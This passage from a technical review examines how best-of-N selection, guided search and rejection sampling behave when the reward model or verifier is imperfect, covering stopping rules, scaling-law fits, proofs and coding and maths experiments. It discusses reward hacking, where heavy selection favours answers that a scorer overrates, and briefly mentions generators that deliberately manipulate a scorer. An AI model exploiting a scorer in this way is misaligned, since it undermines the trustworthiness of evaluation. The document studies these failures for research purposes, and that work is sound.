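A deployed system does not know which answers are correct, so it cannot compute the two means and spreads directly. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that estimates them from the scores alone. As the answers to a prompt arrive, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. It stops when three conditions hold:

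- it has drawn at least 32 answers;
- the lower component has the wider spread;
- the estimated N* is no larger than the number of answers drawn so far.

It then returns the highest-scoring answer it has. If the conditions never hold, it uses its full budget, like ordinary best-of-N.

For the four reward models in the team's full table, the rule cut computation by 21% to 32% at a budget of 8,192 samples. It lowered overall accuracy by no more than about 0.4 percentage points at any budget. The best result came with a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which raised overall accuracy at the full budget from 34.3% to 35.0% when used with the rule. Compared with five variants of an earlier stopping rule, the rule did about as well at small budgets and better at large ones.

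The early-stopping rule reduced the loss of accuracy but did not stop sampling at the peak. In the reward-hacking cases for the Allen Institute model, ordinary best-of-N was right 19.0% of the time at N = 32 and 5.7% at N = 8,192. Early stopping raised the accuracy at N = 8,192 to 11.6%. Always stopping at 32 would have been more accurate in these cases, but less accurate on the problems where more samples help.

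The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one. If wrong answers have a higher mean and a wider spread, accuracy falls from the start, but the rule keeps sampling until the budget runs out. If wrong answers have a higher mean but a narrower spread, accuracy would eventually recover, but the rule may stop sampling before it does. Stopping too early in this way was possible in 1.4% of cases. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the two means differ by at least one point. That lowers the 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also lowers the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

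However, the team calculated these percentages from labelled answers. The percentages show that correct answers usually score higher, but not that a mixture fitted to a few dozen unlabelled scores separates right answers from wrong ones. The two components might instead correspond to long and short answers, or to two common solution methods. On a hard problem, the first 32 answers may all be wrong, and the fit will still divide them into two groups.

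### Locating the turning point from rated answers

A developer who can obtain true ratings for a sample of answers can use HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, to find the turning point. The algorithm relies on their theorem that the curve turns at most once.

The theorem places two conditions on the selection method. As N grows, the higher of any two ranks must become more likely to win relative to the lower. The rate at which a rank's log-probability of winning changes with N must also increase with rank. Best-of-N meets both conditions. The density of the winner's rank u is N u^(N−1), so the ratio of the higher rank's density to the lower's grows with N. The rate of change of the log-density is 1/N + ln u, which increases with u.

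As the previous section explained, the curve is guaranteed to have a single turn only if g, the average quality at each rank, also turns at most once. Normal scores with unequal spreads meet this condition because the logarithm of the ratio between two normal densities is quadratic in the score. The share of correct answers at each score therefore has a single peak or trough.

To find the turning point, HedgeTune looks for the N at which the slope of the held-out judge curve is zero. Differentiating the formula for the curve gives

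∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/N) and negative below. At N = 100 the boundary is at the 99th percentile, so increasing N makes the top 1% of answers more likely to win and the rest less likely. At the turning point, the gain from the first group exactly offsets the loss from the second.

The developer supplies a set of answers, each with the scorer's score and a true rating. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentile ranks, estimates the integral from the ratings, and searches for the N that makes the integral zero. It doesn't need the generator's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration, for which a stronger but more expensive judge could supply the ratings.

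They tested it first on the 60,000 summaries with an artificial flaw among the top scores, where it found the peak of the curve. They then tried a more realistic setting with 800 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chat models, and 12,600 answers to each. They scored the answers with small reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, they made 25% of the labels noisy. A larger reward model supplied the "true" ratings. In runs where the curve rose and fell, choosing N well avoided the decline. In runs where the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best not to select at all. The team also notes that a developer who has only preference data can find a good setting by trial and error.

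HedgeTune's accuracy is limited by its ratings near the top of the ranking. A turning point at N = 1,000 depends mainly on the top 0.1% of answers. If a developer rates 200 random answers to a prompt, there is an 82% chance that none of them comes from that group. The algorithm will still return a number, but it will depend on how the algorithm fills in the missing ratings. If the curve turns twice, the algorithm can also return a low point instead of a peak, because the slope is zero at both.

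### A guarantee based on average error

Huang and colleagues derive a safe range for N when the developer knows only how accurate the scorer is on average. They calculate the range from the scorer's mean squared error, ε², which is the average squared difference between the score and the true rating over answers that the generator normally produces.

The main step follows from the density N u^(N−1), which never exceeds N, so best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as the generator does. Even if it favours the answers that the scorer scores wrongly, the mean squared error among the returned answers is at most Nε², and their average error is at most √(Nε²). These limits grow with N, but a small N may miss the good answers.

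For right-or-wrong tasks with scores between 0 and 1, their result under the strongest assumption about the generator becomes simple. When N is at least 1/π, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is at most a constant times

exp(−πN) + √(Nε²).

The first term is approximately the chance that the sample contains no correct answer, and the second is the possible damage from the scorer's errors. Choosing N close to ln(1/ε)/π balances them reasonably well. If one answer in ten is correct, a mean squared error of 0.0001 gives N = 46 and an error term of about 7 percentage points. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives N = 23 and an error term of 48 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

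Their more general bound covers graded quality and depends on the generator's coverage, C. This measures how much more often an ideal system would produce the good answers than the generator does. With ratings between 0 and 1, the bound is

C ln(1/ε) / N + √(Nε²),

again up to a constant, and the best N is proportional to (C ln(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3). If the typical error ε shrinks to a tenth, the safe N grows by a factor of about five to eight for typical values.

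Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows in proportion to √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. No better guarantee for best-of-N is therefore possible if the developer knows only the mean squared error. Huang and colleagues also show that a selection rule more cautious about high scores can do better.

Many scorers will do much better than the guarantee, because average error does not show where the errors are. The earlier scorer, which ranks 99% of answers perfectly but puts poor ones in the top 1%, has a mean squared error of about 0.0063 if its score for each answer equals the answer's rank. A second scorer that overrates every answer by 0.08 has nearly the same error, 0.0064. The first scorer returns poor answers at large N, but the second never loses quality as N grows. For both, the bound allows errors to reduce quality by about 0.8 at N = 100, which is most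 of the quality range. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure, and that developers may be unable to tell in practice where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

### The same small-N curve can lead to success or failure

Dorner and colleagues prove that measurements at small N cannot by themselves predict accuracy at large N. For any scorer whose accuracy does not approach 100%, any largest tested N and any tolerance, however small, there are two other scorers whose accuracy stays within that tolerance of the original's throughout the tested range. As N grows further, the accuracy of one approaches 0% and that of the other approaches 100%.

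The proof relies on changing only the very top of the ranking. Suppose half the generator's answers are correct (π = 0.5) and the developer tests every N up to 100. In the failing scorer, the highest-scoring 0.01% of wrong answers are moved above every correct answer. In the successful one, the correct answers that already outscore at least 99.99% of wrong ones are moved above every wrong answer. Either change alters accuracy by at most (1 − π)Nδ, where δ is the share of wrong answers involved. At N = 100 this is 0.5 × 100 × 0.0001, or half a percentage point, which few evaluations could detect. At N = 100,000, however, the failing scorer picks a correct answer less than 1% of the time, because a sample that large nearly always includes at least one of the misplaced wrong answers.

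If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as N grows, so the accuracy measured at N = 100 is a lower bound for every larger N. Concavity gives no useful upper bound, though, because a concave curve that appears to have levelled off may still lead to 100% accuracy.

The team found a milder version of this problem with real verifiers. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered GSM8K questions, and models from the same family served as verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then rated its correctness from 0 to 10, and the team averaged five such ratings. On one question, the verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, two verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, performed equally well with few samples, but a noticeable gap opened as the number grew. A developer who compared them only at N = 2 or 3 would have had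 no reason to choose the larger one.

These verifiers were far from the extremes in the proof, and nothing suggests that real scorers often have a disastrous flaw in exactly the top 0.01%. But the experiment shows that early agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, even between two models of the same family on an easy benchmark.

### The assumptions that make prediction possible

The failing scorer in the proof has almost the same score means and standard deviations as the original, so the formula of Yano and colleagues would give almost the same N* for both. The formula can predict behaviour at large N only because it assumes that scores are normally distributed, which lets the ordinary scores determine the shape of the tail. HedgeTune assumes less about the shape, but it needs rated answers from the part of the ranking that best-of-N selects from. Rating a few hundred random answers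 would almost certainly miss the misplaced ones.

The guarantee from Huang and colleagues covers the failing scorer, but only if the developer knows the mean squared error very precisely. To keep the error term below 0.1 at N = 1,000, the mean squared error must be at most 0.00001. If the scorer is either exactly right or completely wrong about each answer, a developer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen answers without finding a mistake to establish such a low error with 95% confidence.

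Doubling N beyond the largest tested value adds much less risk than increasing it tenfold. A flaw in the top 0.1% of a scorer's ranking affects about 10% of the returned answers at N = 100, 18% at N = 200 and 63% at N = 1,000. A developer who intends to use N = 1,000 can test it more reliably by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and having the judge rate only the answer that the scorer selects for each. This takes more computation than a small test, but it needs only one rating per prompt.

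## Experiments that change the scorer and keep the generator

A falling curve shows that a scorer and a judge disagree about the top-ranked answers, but not how a different scorer would have performed. Changing only the scorer, while keeping the generator, prompts and judge fixed, tests this directly. If one scorer's curve falls and another's keeps rising, the generator cannot explain the difference, because both scorers ranked answers from the same generator.

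Measuring ten values of N for eight scorers on 500 prompts can take 40,000 ratings. People often disagree, so each answer may need several raters. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the judge instead of human raters.

### A reward model in place of people

OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues called this reward model the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator produced pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair counted as preferred. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing, and trained scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller scorers that did little better than chance.

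Each scorer then chose among N answers from the same generator, and the gold model rated the chosen answer. As N increased, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the scorers' own scores kept rising. The gold score also rose and then fell when the scorers supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, so the pattern is not unique to best-of-N.

### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the returned answers away from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-N this depends only on N, because the winner's rank has density N u^(N−1) whichever scorer does the ranking. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winner's rank gives

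KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This is about 1.4 at N = 10, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over a single draw closely followed

R = d(a − b d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each scorer. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly further selection pulls it back. The slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

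If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving ln N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives N ≈ 147.

| N | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline after the peak is slow. Sampling 400 times as many answers as the best N loses a third of the gain, and the curve returns to its starting level only at an N of about 24 million. A developer who tested only up to N = 1,000 would see a drop of 0.05 from the peak and could easily mistake it for noise. The best N depends strongly on b. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the best N from 147 to about 1,400.

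The team chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, though it covers only one family of models and one set of prompts.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts behave much less smoothly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the 12-million-parameter scorer chose "A sponge" at N = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 and N = 1,000 it chose the same description of a tornado (−0.34). At N = 3,000 it chose a borehole (0.27), and at N = 30,000 a pothole (0.55).

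### Scorer size, training data and generator size

With the generator and the number of comparisons held constant, a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the scorer's size. Larger scorers had a smaller pull-back constant b and reached better gold scores. Gao and colleagues interpret the decline in b as scorers getting steadily better at handling unusual answers.

More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance, and using them to select answers achieved little. Repeating the same data barely lowered the loss (prediction error), which is 0.693 for a scorer that guesses. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Larger scorers did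 not need noticeably less data to cross the threshold, though the team warned that this contradicted some of their other internal results.

They also suspected that two scorers with the same loss on the held-back comparisons would be equally reliable when used to select answers, regardless of their size and training data. Their results only weakly supported this.

Gao and colleagues also kept the scorer and changed the generator, comparing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger generator's answers were better initially and improved less with selection, but the gold scores for both generators peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and therefore at a similar N. The gap between the scorer's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger generator to exploit the scorer's weaknesses sooner.

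This result suggests that the turning point depends mainly on the scorer, but it comes from tests of only two generators. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their formulas may not hold for generators that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

### What an artificial judge leaves out

Unlike human raters, the gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, so tiredness or changing taste cannot cause the fall. The scorers were trained to imitate it from these consistent labels, yet hard selection still picked answers that they scored wrongly.

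However, the experiment measures only how far the scorers differ from the gold model, which also differs from what people want. For example, the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the right answer to the riddle. If a scorer learns one of the gold model's mistakes, selecting for that mistake looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this unmeasured source of error the main limitation of their work.

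The gold model and the scorers also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made similar mistakes. The scorers would then agree with the gold model more than with people, and a curve based on human ratings might turn earlier or fall further. The experiment shows that imperfect imitation of a judge is enough to make the curve fall, but its values of a and b do not carry over to human ratings.

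### A larger judge and more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and concentrated on training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family acted as the judge. The generator was always Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the scorers had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The team trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. For each scorer, they recorded the highest average gain at any N they tried.

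This peak gain rose almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest scorers, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain for those scorers, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. If the square-root formula continues to hold, going from 600 to 30,000 comparisons raises the peak gain by as much as going from 30,000 to about 3.8 million.

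The trend held with noisy labels. In one set of runs, the team drew each preference at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold scores, which changed about a third of the labels. The results fit the curve slightly less closely, but its shape stayed the same. They also followed a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold near 2,000 may be specific to the older models.

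The number of training prompts increased along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the scorer with the least data was trained on two prompts and the one with the most on 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. A curve that was still rising at N = 8,192 was counted as peaking there, which could make the gains from more data look smaller than they are.

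Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Suppose that a share p of these answers is relevant to a new prompt, and that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Even a perfect ranking of the relevant answers can then yield a gain of at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A second limit, σ√(2 KL), applies however much data the scorer has. The two limits are about equal when N is proportional to pM. By this account, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can use roughly ten times as many samples before the amount of data becomes the limit.

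The model assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise from the answers they were trained on, so the formula is a guide to the shape of the curve. It gives only an approximate upper limit on quality and does not predict that quality will fall.

### Many correct answers that selection misses

In 2024, Brown and colleagues used an answer key, which avoids the problems of an artificial judge, to compare ways of choosing among the same stored answers to GSM8K and MATH problems. One method took the most common final answer, another took the answer that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest, and a third took a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores.

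All three improved at first but levelled off at around 100 samples, so the gap to the oracle line on MATH kept widening.

For some problems, at most 1% of the generator's answers were correct. Majority voting cannot select such rare answers, however many samples the system draws, because a wrong answer remains more common. A good reward model could, in principle, recognise them by their reasoning. To check whether correct answers usually came with sound reasoning, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions whose final answers matched the key. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them, and three of the other nine belonged to a problem whose answer key was wrong.

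The plateau is not universal, since average accuracy generally kept rising with the reward models that Yano and colleagues later applied to these answers.

### Running a program or judging it by its text

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compares an exact check with a learned verifier on a very small programming task. Each hidden program applies four operations in sequence to a whole number, chosen from add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, change sign and square. The system must find a program that behaves the same way. A candidate's true quality is the share of eight test inputs on which it gives the right output.

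One scorer runs the candidate program on the eight inputs. The other is a linear formula that scores the program without running it, using counts of its operations and adjacent pairs of operations. For each task, the team fitted this formula to 1,000 random programs of known quality. Both scorers then chose among up to 2,048 candidates on 60 tasks.

| | Scorer that runs the program | Learned verifier |
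|---|---|---|
| Average quality at N = 1 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Average quality at N = 2,048 | 0.831 | 0.104 |
| Shape of the curve | Rises throughout | Peaks near N = 512, then falls |

The same supply of programs led to a tenfold improvement with one scorer and almost none with the other. But the same eight test inputs both score the programs and judge the final choice, so the execution curve is the oracle line and cannot fall. It does not show how a real test suite, which can pass wrong programs, would perform.

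The learned verifier is also much simpler than commonly used reward models, and the candidates are short random programs, not answers from a language model. Quality at N = 2,048 was still slightly above that of a single random draw, so Reddy M and Karmakar overstate their result when they write that selection "inverts" such a verifier.

Their larger follow-up used ten operations, about ten billion possible programs, 16 test inputs and up to 4,096 candidates. Before running it, they registered a prediction that the simple verifier's choices would again get worse at large N. Instead, the average quality of its choices levelled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096, a difference well within chance. With a stronger verifier, which combined many decision trees and used 359 features of each program, average quality rose from 0.056 to 0.357 and was still rising at N = 4,096.

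Even the stronger verifier used its samples less efficiently as N grew. At N = 4,096, the answers it chose achieved 59% of the quality of those chosen by the execution check, compared with 32% for the simple verifier. If scores and quality followed a joint normal distribution, these percentages should roughly match the correlations between score and quality, which were about 0.77 for the stronger verifier and 0.50 for the simple one. Both percentages were lower, so normally distributed noise cannot account for all of the verifiers' errors.

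In the follow-up, the team had planned to detect a fall in quality by comparing each task's final quality with its highest quality at any of 13 values of N. The highest of 13 noisy measurements is usually too high, so this test can show a fall even when true quality keeps rising with N. They declared the test invalid and compared two fixed values of N instead, which showed that the stronger verifier's choices had improved between N = 1,024 and N = 4,096.

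In a further experiment, language models judged code without running it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for two benchmarks of short coding problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the programs, and the benchmarks' tests determined the programs' true quality. On MBPP, the quality of Haiku's choices, as a percentage of the best available, fell from 84% at N = 2 to 73% at N = 32. Sonnet's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

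These percentages measure how far the choices lag behind the oracle line, so they can fall while the chosen programs improve. Reddy M and Karmakar also excluded problems on which all the programs were equally good, which left 60 problems from MBPP and only 18 from HumanEval. The experiment supports the view that a stronger judge wastes fewer samples, but N = 32 is too small to show how either judge would perform under heavy selection.

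### Search guided by a scorer

Guided search uses the scorer while the generator is still working, whereas best-of-N scores only finished answers. In beam search, for example, the generator writes possible next steps for several partial solutions, the scorer rates the results, and the system extends the few rated highest. The aim is to avoid wasting computation on unpromising lines of reasoning. The scorer is often a process reward model, which is trained to rate individual steps.

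*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. It tested two types of scorer: one estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. With both types, guided search was more likely than repeated sampling to produce at least one correct solution when there were few samples. As the number of samples grew, guided search improved more slowly and eventually fell behind.

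A weak scorer in best-of-N can rank a correct answer too low, but the answer is still in the sample. In guided search, a weak scorer also lowers the oracle line, because it can discard a promising partial solution before the generator finishes it. If a developer measures the selection gap only among finished solutions, the gap may look small because the search has already removed partial solutions that would have led to correct answers.

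*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem with final answers. On 23 mathematics problems, with one generator and its matching process reward model, guided search did not outperform best-of-N even though it used more compute. The reward model's scores were poor estimates of how promising a partial solution was, and became less reliable as solutions got longer. Twenty-three problems are too few to establish how large the disadvantage is in general.

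A small error rate at each step can make a search fail often. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a search that keeps only the top-scoring partial solution. It fails as soon as a dead end, meaning a partial solution that can no longer reach the right answer, outscores all those that still can. If this happens with probability 3% at each of 20 steps, about 46% of searches fail. Keeping the top w partial solutions reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the search still fails if w dead ends outscore every viable partial solution at the same step.

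Their mathematical model assumes that scores become more accurate towards the end of a solution, but *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found the opposite. The compounding does not depend on this assumption, since it needs only some chance of error at each step. It may be less severe for generators that can correct their own mistakes, because they can still reach a correct answer from most partial solutions.

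Joo and Klabjan also kept the generator and scorer fixed and changed how the search used the scores. Their rule keeps high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another, so that similar solutions with the same error cannot take every place. It improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average. Part of the loss in guided search therefore comes from relying too heavily on the highest scores, and a developer can reduce it without a better scorer.

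### Whether a stronger scorer removes the fall

In the experiments that varied the scorer's strength, stronger scorers chose better answers from the same generator. This holds for the artificial judges, the programming tasks and the language models that judged code. The smooth rise and fall, and the formulas for it, come only from the experiments in which one reward model scored the answers that another chose.

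Results are less uniform on tasks graded by answer keys or program execution. Accuracy fell with Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K verifier and with some of Gui and colleagues' reward models, and quality fell with the learned verifier in the smaller programming task. But ArmoRM's results on MATH levelled off, as did the simple verifier's in the larger programming task. A weak scorer always fails to capture some of the available quality, but it does not always make the returned answers worse at the sample counts tested so far.

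According to Gao and colleagues' formula, a stronger scorer can only postpone the fall, because any value of b above zero eventually produces one. But the delay can be long. With a = 1, halving b from 0.25 to 0.125 moves the turning point from 147 samples to about 24 million, far more than most developers would draw for one prompt. The formula predicts unlimited losses, so it must eventually fail for any quality measure with a lowest possible value, and nobody has tested it anywhere near 24 million samples.

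With Reddy M and Karmakar's stronger verifier, answers did not get worse up to N = 4,096. They might still start to get worse at a larger N, such as 10,000, or they might never do so. Dorner and colleagues proved that results at small N cannot distinguish these two cases.

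## Pass-or-fail checks and the wrong answers they accept

Many systems replace a graded score with a pass-or-fail check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a reference answer, and usually sample until an answer passes. If the check never passes a wrong answer, extra attempts can only help. But most checks pass some wrong answers, and more sampling does not fix that.

### How often an accepted answer is correct

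For one prompt, let p be the probability that a single answer is correct. Let T be the share of correct answers that pass the check, and F the share of wrong answers that pass. Each draw then has three possible outcomes:

- the answer is correct and passes, with probability T p;
- the answer is wrong and passes, with probability F (1 − p);
- the answer fails, and the system draws again.

A failure puts the system back where it started, so earlier failures do not change the chances on the next draw. The probability that the accepted answer is correct is therefore the first probability as a share of the first two:

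accuracy = T p / (T p + F (1 − p)).

The average number of draws is one divided by the probability of passing:

expected draws = 1 / (T p + F (1 − p)).

Suppose the generator is right 5% of the time, and the check passes every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Each draw then has a 5% chance of being correct and passing, and a 1.9% chance of being wrong and passing. An accepted answer is therefore correct about 72% of the time (0.05/0.069), and getting an accepted answer takes 14.5 draws on average. Allowing a thousand attempts does not raise the 72%, even though a thousand answers would almost certainly include a correct one.

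The same check performs very differently on easier and harder prompts.

| Generator's accuracy (p) | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 93% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 72% | 14.5 |
| 1% | 34% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 48 |

The average number of draws never exceeds 1/F, which is 50 here, because a wrong answer eventually passes even if the generator cannot solve the problem.

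By the accuracy formula, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are T/F times the odds that a random answer is correct. With p = 0.05, the odds for a random answer are 1 to 19. For accepted answers to be 99% correct, the check can pass only about one in 1,900 wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that rejecting correct answers is a smaller problem, because the system can draw more answers. This is true of a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. But if a check accepts 2% of wrong answers (F = 0.02), rejecting half of the correct answers lowers accuracy in the example from 72% to 57%, because wrong answers get more chances to pass first.

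### Rejection sampling and best-of-N at equal cost

Best-of-N can also use a pass-or-fail check. It draws N answers and returns one that passed, or one that failed if none passed. In the example above, best-of-15 takes about as much compute as rejection sampling does on average. But there is a 34% chance that none of the 15 passes, so best-of-15 is right only 48% of the time, compared with 72% for rejection sampling. Best-of-N needs about 60 draws to reach 71%.

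Rejection sampling does better because it stops when an answer passes and keeps drawing when none has. But the number of draws is less predictable, and one run in twenty takes more than 42.

Dorner and colleagues also found that rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of draws. This holds for graded scores too, and the density of the winner's rank explains why. For best-of-N, that density never exceeds N. Rejection sampling with the threshold set at the top 1/N of answers also takes N draws on average, but its density is N at every rank above the threshold and zero below it. Moving all the weight to the top cannot reduce quality if higher-ranked answers are never worse on average.

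Rejection sampling can lose its advantage over best-of-N if the scorer misranks the top answers. The scorer in the earlier example ranked 99% of answers perfectly but put poor ones in the top 1%. With 11 draws on average, rejection sampling gives a quality of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for best-of-11. With 100 draws on average, the threshold admits only that top 1%, so quality falls to 0.20, compared with 0.49 for best-of-100.

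### Tests that pass wrong programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often short test suites pass wrong programs on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They checked programs with each benchmark's original tests and treated the results of extended versions with many more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the truth. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

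Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, was right on its first attempt more often than some weaker models' passing programs were, so no amount of resampling with these tests could bring those models up to its level.

The accuracy formula predicts this pattern even if wrong programs from every model pass equally often, because a weaker model has a lower p. Stroebl and colleagues also speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. This may be true, but the pattern alone does not show it.

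Most of the errors came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other wrong programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

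Extended tests also reject some correct programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an inspection of programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half were actually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP problems on which the extended tests rejected every program that passed the original tests, but their results may still count some correct programs as wrong.

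### The cost of a wrong answer

A program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues scored each result. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong program that passed the original tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. If no program passed within K attempts, the system returned nothing and scored 0. They calculated the average score for each K up to 200, shuffling the stored programs 1,000 times.

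When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best K was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models the team plotted, even though the calculation included no penalty for computation. When the penalty for wrong programs was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. At low penalties, the best K varied widely between models and was much higher for Code Llama. The team could not explain this difference.

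If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(c + 1). With c = 4, that threshold is 80%. The prompt with 72% accuracy falls below it, so the system would do better to return no answer there.

Under this rule, for one prompt with known p, T and F, every further attempt helps if the benefits of accepting an answer outweigh the drawbacks. Otherwise, even the first attempt is a mistake. A limit of five attempts can be best only when prompts vary in difficulty and the system cannot identify the hard ones.

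### Why later acceptances are less reliable

In these experiments, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This happened even though each new attempt at a given prompt has the same chance of being right, because the system stops working on a prompt once an answer passes. Easy prompts usually drop out within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones.

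Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model with only two kinds of problem. Using values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they treat 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance that each attempt is correct, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. For both kinds, the check passes all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results.

| Attempt | Hard problems, as a share of those still open | Wrong programs, as a share of those accepted on this attempt |
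|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

By the third attempt, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. The system should stop after two attempts if the harm from accepting a wrong program equals the benefit from accepting a correct one, and after one attempt if the harm is twice the benefit.

In this example, the curve rises if unanswered problems count as failures and falls if they are excluded. With one attempt, the system solves 56% of all problems, and 84% of its accepted programs are correct. With unlimited attempts, both figures are 72%. Accuracy among accepted programs falls even though the check's error rates stay the same. The earlier argument that a falling curve shows misranking does not apply to a plot of this accuracy, because the plot averages over a different set of problems at each attempt limit.

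### People re-rate accepted answers

In mathematics, the usual check compares the final answer with a reference, so it can pass a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. For *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people look for such solutions and grouped the results by how many attempts each problem had taken.

Qwen3-8B generated up to eight solutions per problem, and the problems were sorted into groups by when the first solutions passed. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

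| Judge | Wrong, 2 attempts | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The increase from 28% to 35% could be chance with samples of this size, but the increase from 28% to 49% is about three times its standard error. The better language model found about half as many errors as the mathematicians and the other about a quarter as many, though the upward trend appeared in both models' results. A developer who relied on either model would have known that later acceptances were less reliable, but would have greatly underestimated how many were wrong.

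Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of wrong answers rises with the number of attempts. They assume that the check passes every correct solution, that F is the same for all problems, and that all values of p are equally common. Under these assumptions, if exactly one of N attempts passes, the chance that it is wrong works out at
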